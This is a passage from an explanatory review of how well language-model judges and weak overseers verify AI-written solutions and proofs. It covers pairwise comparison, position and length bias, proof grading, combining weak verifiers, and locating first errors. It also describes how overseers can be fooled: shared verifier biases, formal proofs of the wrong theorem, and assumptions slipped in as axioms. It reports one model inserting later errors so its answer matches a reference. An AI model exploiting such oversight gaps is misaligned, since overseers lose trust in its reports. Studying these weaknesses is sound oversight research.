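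Researchers disagree about which solutions to compare. Singh and colleagues found that on one set of programming problems, their Swiss pairing chose correctly 76.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for random pairing. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing made rankings consistent faster, probably because similar solutions are the hardest to tell apart. They also found that V1 had lower bias than SCORPIO on the same problems, which might explain V1's advantage there.

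### How much of the advantage is just fewer ties

A judge that gives 12 of 16 programs the same top score may still be able to tell them apart. If so, comparing pairs of them helps mainly because the scoring scale is too coarse, and a finer scale should help just as much.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) had two Gemini models judge text descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land, either by scoring each description from 0 to 10 or by choosing the better of two. With ties counted as half right, the weaker model was right 57.1% of the time when scoring and 65.2% when comparing, and the stronger one 55.3% and 66.0%. The stronger model was worse at scoring because it used so few different scores. Out of 2,046 descriptions, it gave 731 a 9 and 274 a 0, and half of the pairs it scored were ties. When two landings were almost equally good, both models were near chance in either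 format.

Yu also found that some of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. The official reward counted a craft standing still with its engines slightly on as not landed, but the instructions never mentioned this. Part of the shortfall in accuracy therefore comes from how the judgments were scored.

Landesberg's experiment with chatbot responses supports the same conclusion. Among pairs that didn't tie, the judge's scores agreed with the reference preference 75.2% of the time, and its direct comparisons agreed 81.1% of the time. With ties counted as half right, the figures were 60.5% and 80.6%, so most of the advantage came from avoiding ties. When the judge had scored two responses equally but the reference labels favored one, a direct comparison picked the favored response 78.5% of the time.

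Better scores can remove the advantage of comparisons. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked open models to judge political texts on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. The models' scores from 1 to 9 bunched around a few numbers, and comparisons did better than these raw scores. The researchers also averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it before outputting one. If a model puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, this gives 7.4 instead of 7.

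With a few examples in the prompt, the weighted scores matched or beat comparisons. For the largest Qwen model tested, both methods agreed with people's choices between pairs of texts 77%, 81% and 67% of the time on the three sets. The weighted scores did better at ordering whole collections. On campaign advertisements, for example, their rank correlation with the human ordering was 0.92, versus 0.87 for comparisons. They also need less computation, since each text is scored only once. However, some companies don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to each score, and reasoning before answering can push nearly all of the probability onto one score.

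On reasoning tasks, comparisons seem to do more than break ties. Averaging repeated scores also produces a finer scale, but Buvanesh and colleagues found that this left more bias than rating solutions together. One of their examples, a competition problem asking for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, shows why. The correct answer was 1/576, but one solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and got 576. The model gave this solution 10 out of 10 on 19 of 20 tries when rating it alone, but a 1 or a 2 on 17 of 20 tries when rating it in random groups of four. In one of those groups, three solutions said 576 and one said 1/576. The disagreement led the model to check whether the numbers could be less than 1, and it found the mistake even though most of the group had made it.

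But comparing doesn't always beat judging one solution at a time. Landesberg tested choices between two responses and found that comparing captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while scoring captured 21.1%. These figures include 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, which raised the totals. When the judge had to choose among four responses, with every pair compared and token use taken into account, comparing did worse than scoring, both with a small judge and in a pilot with a stronger one.

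A weak judge may gain more from being told what to look for than from seeing two solutions side by side. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, smaller models judged solutions on specific aspects, such as whether the logic was sound. Comparing solutions one aspect at a time usually worked best. When GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5.2's solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it chose the right answer for 82.7% of problems with this method, and for 78.0% when it approved or rejected each solution separately on the same aspects. When asked only "which solution is better?", it chose the right answer for 69.3%, even with five votes per pair. Across two solvers and five sets of tasks, this general question did worse than the separate approvals in nine cases out of ten.

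### Order, length and other biases

Comparing two solutions cancels any bias that affects both equally, such as a model's tendency to approve of its own work when it wrote both, but it doesn't cancel a bias toward a feature that only one has.

Model judges often favor a solution because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks the first solution regardless of quality on 30% of pairs and judges the other 70% on their merits with 90% accuracy. It will be right 93% of the time if the correct solution always comes first, 63% if it always comes second, and 78% on average if the order is random.

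The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. In the tournament experiments, a preference counted only if it was the same both times, and otherwise the procedure picked at random. In the example above, this also gives 78%, because a coin toss on the pairs decided by position is no more accurate than a random order. Asking twice does, however, show which pairs the judge couldn't decide on their merits, and it stops anyone from gaining an advantage by controlling the order. Random order can be good enough for training. When Yu simulated a judge with a strong position bias, a policy trained on its comparisons scored 250 at landing the spacecraft, close to the 262 reached with error-free labels.

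Reversing the order of the two solutions doesn't correct a bias toward length, since the same solution is longer in either order. A judge that prefers long solutions will tend to misrank pairs in which the incorrect solution is longer. On pairs where this raises the chance of a mistake above 50%, extra votes make the result worse. Landesberg used response length to adjust judges' scores. This slightly improved the final selections by breaking ties, but the adjusted scores agreed with the reference preferences 3.7 points less often.

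Landesberg cites a 2025 paper by Jeong and colleagues, *The comparative trap*, which found that such biases in model judges became stronger when the judges compared responses in pairs. One plausible reason is that seeing two similar responses side by side draws attention to their differences, and the most visible difference may be style or length.

### When comparing is the easier task

All of these results come from tasks where the judge knows what a good answer looks like. Choosing between research proposals is harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) and found that newer models scored near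 or below chance. With so few pairs, the 60% score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the best original result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

These models may judge research better than their agreement with experts suggests. As Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, TASTE measures agreement with expert preferences, not how the research turned out. Their own test measures results. It gives a model a machine learning problem and lets it design a series of experiments, which a separate agent runs. The best model matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. However, the model in this test could learn from each experiment before designing the next, while the models in TASTE had to choose between two written plans.

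Comparing solutions is easier than judging one alone when another solution supplies information the overseer lacks. In the problem about three positive numbers, the answer 1/576 exposed an assumption that the model had missed 19 times out of 20. The comparison would not have exposed it if every solution in the group had made the same assumption. Comparing two research proposals may not help either, because they can differ in many ways without either revealing a flaw in the other.

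The size of the difference also matters. Landesberg's judge chose correctly on 66.3% of pairs when the two responses were close in quality and on 94.1% when they were far apart. A test full of easy pairs can therefore make an overseer look much better than it will be in use. Before training a policy, Yu checked that the judge could tell a landing on the left side of the pad from one on the right, and it was correct 98% of the time. But an untrained policy almost always crashes, so in the first trial the judge mostly compared crashes, and every run crashed in every episode. Yu then added speed and leg contact to the descriptions, and the policies learned to prefer the left side. They still landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for policies trained on perfect comparisons. The judge was right 53% of the time when comparing crashes of similar severity.

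## Verifying a whole solution

When two solutions both fail, such as two attempted landings that end in crashes, an overseer who compares them still has to pick the better one, while an overseer who judges each separately can reject both. But judging a solution on its own requires a standard of correctness, and the overseer has no second solution to draw their attention to a mistake they missed.

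### How an overseer reaches a verdict

An overseer can solve the problem again and compare final answers, or read the solution and check each step. If somebody has already written a correct solution, the overseer can compare the new one with it. If the solution is computer code or a formal proof, a program can do the checking. (For simple facts, recognition may be enough. *The Future of Facts* found that models learn to recognize a new fact before they can produce it.)

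Model judges often solve the problem again without being told to. Zhou and colleagues studied judges that write out their reasoning and then answer "correct" or "incorrect". Many of them worked out their own answer and rejected any solution that disagreed with it, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the judges' false negatives (correct solutions they rejected) involved this mistake.

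A reference solution helps much more with final answers than with proofs. In the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, a judge that had the correct final answer agreed almost perfectly with the true grades. But in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), giving judges the official solutions to competition problems changed GPT-5's accuracy on proofs from 89.3% to 89.0%, and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. None of the eight judges gained much. The judge still has to read the proof, because a correct proof can look nothing like the official one, and a proof that closely follows the official one can still have a gap.

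### How difficulty and the solver's skill affect verdicts

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and judges. Each model made 64 attempts at each of about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all the models. The judges then gave verdicts on eight of each model's attempts at each problem, half of them correct where possible.

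The judges accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

The solver's skill mainly affected how well judges assessed incorrect solutions. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used problems that every solver had gotten wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't due to the stronger model failing only on harder problems.

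Weak solvers tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong solvers are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. For example, Step 4 of Solution A correctly subtracts a wrong number. A judge looking for inconsistencies will find none in such a solution.

Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at judging solutions, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, the judges' accuracy rose steadily with their ability to solve such problems. On hard mathematics problems, it leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard reasoning problems, the judges did worse than guessing.

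Paying for a stronger judge isn't always worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judge the same solutions, and measured how much accuracy improved when they discarded the ones each judge rejected. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, because both judges accepted nearly all the correct solutions. It also shrank on very hard problems, and on solutions by strong solvers, because both judges missed most of the errors. In all these cases, neither judge improved accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points, so the cheaper judge could replace GPT-4o only where neither helped much.

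A good filter helps weaker solvers most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B in accuracy by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their solutions and by 2.5 points afterward.

Reasoning models and the larger Qwen3-235B also found stronger solvers' errors harder to catch than weaker solvers' errors. This is a bad sign for weak overseers, who will mostly judge solvers stronger than themselves.

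### How often an accepted solution is wrong

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 40 are correct. An overseer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The overseer's verdict is right 78% of the time, but 18 of the 54 accepted solutions are incorrect. That is one in three.

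This share depends on how many of the solutions were correct. If 80 of the 100 are correct, the same overseer accepts 72 correct solutions and 6 incorrect ones, so only 8% of accepted solutions are wrong. If 10 are correct, the overseer accepts 9 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones, so 75% are wrong. An overseer who seems reliable on routine problems can therefore accept mostly wrong solutions to problems the model rarely solves, even if the overseer's error rates stay the same. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest the error rates would rise, because judges accept fewer correct solutions to hard problems.

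Rejecting more incorrect solutions helps much more here than accepting more correct ones. In the original example, if the overseer accepted every correct solution, 31% of accepted solutions would still be wrong. If they instead accepted only 10% of the incorrect ones, that share would fall to 14%.

### How model verdicts compare with experts' verdicts

Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 people with olympiad experience grade 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human grade 89.3% of the time with one reading and 90.8% with a majority vote over five. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do.

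That 90.4% is how often two people agree when both can be wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy. If each person errs independently on 5% of proofs, they agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). By the same reasoning, GPT-5, which matches such a person's grades 89.3% of the time, would be right about 94% of the time, making it only slightly less accurate than one human grader. This assumes that the model and the people make unrelated mistakes. But most disagreements between the graders arose because one of them had overlooked an error, and a model may well overlook the same errors.

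Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge could score 64% by rejecting every proof. GPT-4.1 scored less than that, at 61.4%. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set.

Results are worse in university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 problems at about the level of a final-year undergraduate or new graduate student. Specialists in each field scored the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven models scored the same proofs using a rubric. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

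| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Flawed share of passed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the experts' pass rate. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because its mistakes offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones, more than any other judge did.

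These totals imply that GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the good proofs. If it kept the same error rates on a set where only 10% of the proofs were good, almost four in five of the proofs it passed would be flawed.

The judges' leniency varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick on average scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower than the experts, apparently because it penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that specialists take for granted. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, but not GPT-5.2 Pro, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

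More detailed instructions didn't fix this. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without derivation. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second. The experts had graded by the first rubric, so this isn't a clean test of whether instructions help.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested models on finer grades. They took correct solutions to the six problems of a 2025 American olympiad and introduced errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points out of seven. This produced 48 solutions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size.

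Two experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and no model exceeded 0.53 without them. Most of the models examined in detail scored solutions too high. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.7 too few.

Grading out of seven is harder than giving a verdict, which explains some of the difference from the Open Proof Corpus. The introduced errors may also be unusually hard to spot, since everything around them comes from a correct solution. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models don't mean much.

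Ospanov and colleagues improved a model's grading by having it write a defense of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair each defense was. The model rated the defenses more often for grades that looked promising or uncertain. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. The method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help with an open problem.

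### Why students' solutions are harder to judge

Most tests of model judges use solutions that models wrote. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, compared 224 students' answers to 14 high-school exam problems with 224 model-written answers to the same problems. The judges had a reference solution and a rubric for both. This table gives the share of answers on which each judge's score was at least two points away from the expert's:

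| Judge | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The students' answers weren't inherently ambiguous. When a second person graded 50 of them, the score matched the first grader's 82% of the time and never differed from it by two points.

Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do. They converted each erroneous passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar passages would lie close together. The students' errors were more spread out than the models', which formed tight clusters. The researchers also measured how well a small language model could predict the next step in each passage. The highest probability it gave to any part of that step averaged 0.33 for models'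 errors and 0.11 for students'.

Gemini 3 Pro's grading errors don't seem to be caused mainly by untidy writing. The researchers rewrote 72 answers it had badly misgraded in a standard style, without changing the reasoning, and it still misgraded 89% of them by at least two points. Telling it to verify the answer before scoring increased its rate of serious grading errors on students' answers from 28.7% to 34.8%.

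None of this proves that unfamiliar reasoning causes the errors. The two sets might also differ in how many answers deserved partial credit, and graders have more room to disagree about those answers. In 26 of 64 serious disagreements, Gemini 3 Pro and the experts differed mainly over how many points to deduct for a mistake. Often Gemini gave credit for later work that depended on a miscalculation, while the expert followed the rubric and gave none.

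These results fit the finding that strong solvers' errors are harder to catch. A judge may do best on mistakes that are both familiar and obvious. Students make unfamiliar mistakes and strong models make less obvious ones, so a judge's score on solutions by ordinary models could overstate its accuracy on solutions by students and strong models.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

If no single judge is reliable, an overseer can combine several. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and used 33 open models to choose the best answer. Some verifiers were far better than others, so averaging their scores gave the bad ones too much influence. The researchers could have measured each verifier's accuracy with thousands of labeled answers, but labels are expensive.

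The Weaver method estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into "accept" or "reject" and drops the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that the remaining verifiers make independent mistakes, so it attributes any agreement beyond chance to the verifiers being right.

To see how this works, suppose each verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of verifier i, and let bᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

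P(i and j agree) = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) = (1 + bᵢbⱼ)/2

So we can calculate the product bᵢbⱼ from the rate of agreement. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, verifiers 1 and 3 agree 58%, and verifiers 2 and 3 agree 56%. Then b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.16 and b₂b₃ = 0.12. This gives b₁² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8 and verifier 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3. This requires no labeled answers, but we have to assume that the verifiers are better than chance.

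Each verifier's accuracy determines its weight. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and verifier 1 accepts an answer that the other two reject. A simple majority vote would reject the answer, but the odds that it is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

The full method lets a verifier have different accuracies on correct and incorrect answers, and fits all the pairs at once. It also needs to know roughly what share of answers are correct, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated by labeling 1% of the data. Across four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the methods chose a correct answer this often:

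| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Ceiling (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Weaver captured most of the available improvement using verifiers no larger than about 72 billion parameters. With a smaller solver and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, it reached 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for taking the most common answer. Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of compute, but a very small model trained to imitate their combined score retained about 98% of Weaver's accuracy.

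The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. If two verifiers both overrate confident writing, they will often agree, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the answers were correct.

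### Rejecting a solution if any check finds an error

Another remedy, pessimistic verification, aims to reduce false positives. The overseer checks a solution several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits proofs because models often miss errors but, if capable enough, rarely invent them.

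Majority voting can catch fewer errors than a single check when errors are hard to spot. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding a particular error. With three independent checks, a majority finds it only 22% of the time, while at least one finds it 66% of the time. In tests by Huang and colleagues, majority voting barely changed the results, while pessimistic verification, which rejects a solution if any check finds an error, kept improving with more checks.

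Requiring a solution to pass several checks makes an overseer reject more correct solutions as well as more incorrect ones. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example made three independent checks and rejected any solution that failed one. They would accept only 3% of incorrect solutions instead of 30%, so about 5% of accepted solutions would be wrong instead of one in three. But they would also accept only 73% of correct solutions, down from 90%.

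Repeating the same check doesn't help with an error that the model misses every time. Huang and colleagues therefore also had the model examine the proof in smaller pieces. Their progressive version works as follows:

1. The model checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately, concentrating on that half.
3. It keeps halving the pieces until they reach a minimum length or it has completed a set number of rounds.
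4. It rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error.

With three rounds, this takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a proof with an obvious error needs only one.

In a test on 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had graded, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of correct proofs and caught about 66% of flawed ones with a single check. With the progressive method, it accepted 85.0% of correct proofs and caught 81.6% of flawed ones. If 40% of the proofs were correct, the share of accepted proofs that were wrong would fall from about 36% with a single check to about 25% with the progressive method.

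Some of the apparent false negatives were the experts' mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where the method rejected a proof that the experts had marked correct:

| Judge | Serious error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The three stronger judges had usually found a real problem, so comparing them with the experts' grades understated their accuracy. The weakest judge, however, had usually invented an error. Pessimistic verification is therefore risky for a weak overseer, because each extra check gives it another chance to reject a good proof over an error that isn't there.

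The method can also help a model improve its own work. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, check them, and revise them when it found an error. The model scored 13 out of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks, and 22 with progressive checks. Progressive checks used about a quarter fewer tokens than repeated ones. Each score comes from a single run on six problems, and the score on one problem fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

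### Proofs that a computer can check

Overseers can also ask for proofs in a form that is easier to check. In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a model rewrites each solution as a series of states, each listing everything established so far. Every change between states needs a justification, which can be a known result, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model judges then check whether each justification accounts for the whole change.

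Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on 95 proofs with deliberate errors. Judges caught 94.7% of the errors in the rewritten proofs and 83.2% when reading the original proofs as a whole. Most of the difference came from unstated assumptions, of which judges caught 90.6% in the rewritten proofs and 62.5% in the originals. Rewriting made no difference for arithmetic mistakes or misapplied theorems, which are already visible on the page.

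The judges in this system are still language models and can be wrong. Lean removes that source of error because a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel works the same way however clever the proof is, so an overseer can rely on it without understanding the argument.

Mathematicians have used Lean to settle doubts about proofs that are hard to check by hand. In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a 2020 blog post, Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Scholze still had some doubts about the proof and believed that nobody else had checked its details. A team led by Johan Commelin finished verifying the theorem in Lean in 2022.

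Saldivar and Slivinski warn that a proof checker can verify a proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. Suppose the file is meant to state the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeta function. For some complex numbers s, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … , and mathematicians extend it to other values of s, where the sum doesn't converge. People would have to check that the theorem in the file means that every zero of the extended function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

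Suppose someone formalized the Riemann hypothesis using only the values of s for which the zeta function's sum converges. The function has no zeros there, so the statement that every zero has real part 1/2 would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would have no bearing on the real hypothesis. People also need to check which axioms a proof uses, because someone can add an assumption to a Lean file as an axiom and derive the theorem from it.

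These checks are manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. They are much harder for theorems in a new area, like those El Louadi examined, whose statements relied on 218 custom definitions. Lean can check the proof, but a weak overseer may lack the expertise to judge whether a new definition captures the intended idea.

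## Locating the first error

Repairing a flawed proof, or training a model on its separate steps, requires knowing where the mistake is. Lean reports the line where its check failed, but an overseer who rejects a proof written in ordinary prose has to find the mistake by reading.

### Why researchers usually label only the first error

Labels for every step would give more information, but annotators can disagree about steps that build on an earlier mistake, like step 4 of Solution A. Annotators who only have to find the first error avoid this problem and can stop reading there.

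ProcessBench, the test from Zheng and colleagues, uses labels of this kind. It has about 3,400 solutions in four sets, ranging from grade-school to olympiad problems. A model's F1 score on each set combines its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, and its overall score is the average of the four F1 scores.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the hardest set, OpenAI's o1-mini correctly identified the first wrong step in 74.8% of flawed solutions and answered "none" for 91.7% of correct ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, was 82.4%.

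Blind guessing gives an F1 well below 50%. Suppose an overseer says "none" half the time and otherwise picks one of ten steps at random. They will be right on 50% of correct solutions but only 5% of flawed ones, for an F1 of about 9%.

### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Early language models often made their answers worse when asked to correct their own reasoning. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the models were failing to find their mistakes or failing to fix them.

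One dataset contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. In one solution, the model left the word "hypochlorite" out of its list in step 4, then put it back in the right place in its final answer. People with no special training could find mistakes like this and almost always agreed on where they were.

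The models of the time could not find mistakes reliably. GPT-4 did best, but when it read the whole solution and named a step, it gave the right location (or correctly said there was no mistake) only 39.8% of the time. Judging each step separately raised this to 52.9%. However, the more separate judgments a model made about a solution, the more often it reported a mistake where there was none.

The researchers then told the model where the first mistake was and had it try again from there. This improved results on all five tasks and did little harm to answers that were already correct, so finding the mistake had been the main obstacle. A small classifier trained on other tasks located mistakes better than a large model that was only prompted to find them.

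Models might be expected to do better with a correct solution to compare against. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tried this with models from 2024. Besides showing the reference solution as written, they had each model adapt it to the method of the flawed solution, changing only what was necessary. On 2,077 flawed solutions to competition-style problems, the models named the right step this often:

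| Model | No reference | Reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Picking a step at random would find the first error 9.5% of the time. The reference solution helped, but it often used a different method, with fewer steps and different intermediate results. A difference between it and the flawed solution could therefore come from an error or just from the change of method. Adapting the reference solution removed some of these harmless differences.

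It didn't help Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems. The model often left the original mistake in place and made new ones later so that the final answer would match. In one example, it did the same step correctly when solving the problem itself. Across the models, the ability to solve a problem poorly predicted the ability to locate the error in somebody else's attempt.

### From ProcessBench to harder proofs

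Scores on ProcessBench are now fairly high. o1-mini, a model from 2024, has an average F1 of 87.9%. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 75.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model they trained to judge steps.

High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to difficult proofs. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify* that only about a tenth of ProcessBench problems are open-ended and that the solutions come from fairly weak models. They built a harder test from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, with solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 58.0% on ProcessBench but only 2.5% on the new test.

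The labels took a lot of expert time. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63 minutes, which comes to about 510 hours for 200 solutions. The longest took up to four hours. The annotators could use official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models.

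They marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right and still produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

When Pandit and colleagues asked models directly for the first error, the results were:

| Model | Right step in flawed solutions | "None" for correct solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
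| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 78.6% | 69.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 49.4% | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% | 85.7% | 60.0% |
| o4-mini | 41.8% | 92.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 81.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 97.6% | 2.5% |

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Weaker models failed mostly because they accepted nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues describe several models as worse than random guessing, but their baseline, an F1 of 50%, is too high for this task because random guessing would rarely pick the right step.

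In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. The annotators caught this, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, marked the step correct without mentioning the generalization.

A model can be asked for the location of the first error directly, or it can be asked to label every step, with the first step it marks wrong taken as its answer. Labeling every step worked better for 12 of 23 models, including most of the strongest ones. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 52.5% to 62.8% but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step forces a model to read more closely, which helps only if the model can judge the steps.

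Longer reasoning also helped. When gpt-oss-120B used its highest reasoning setting instead of its lowest, its F1 for labeling individual steps rose from 61.5% to 74.6%. A majority vote over up to 16 quick readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B gave almost no improvement, probably because the model missed the same errors each time.

### Did models verify better than they solved?

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own steps. For a given solution, the model usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had gotten right. They conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

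This comparison favors verification, however. Suppose 6 of the 10 steps in a solution are correct. A model that accepts every step without reading it will judge 60% of them correctly, the same share it got right when solving. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than accepting everything, not that they could catch the errors that matter. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in any others.

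*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares proving and verifying more directly. Its test has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, with expert verdicts and detailed analyses. On 31 problems that 11 model configurations both solved and judged, the better provers rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). But proving skill correlated only weakly with overall verifying skill (0.21), because some strong provers rejected too many valid proofs.

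On the full test, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs and accepted 78.9% of valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of invalid proofs but accepted 96.4% of valid ones. Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 had rejected a valid proof and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation.

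### How well people agree on the location

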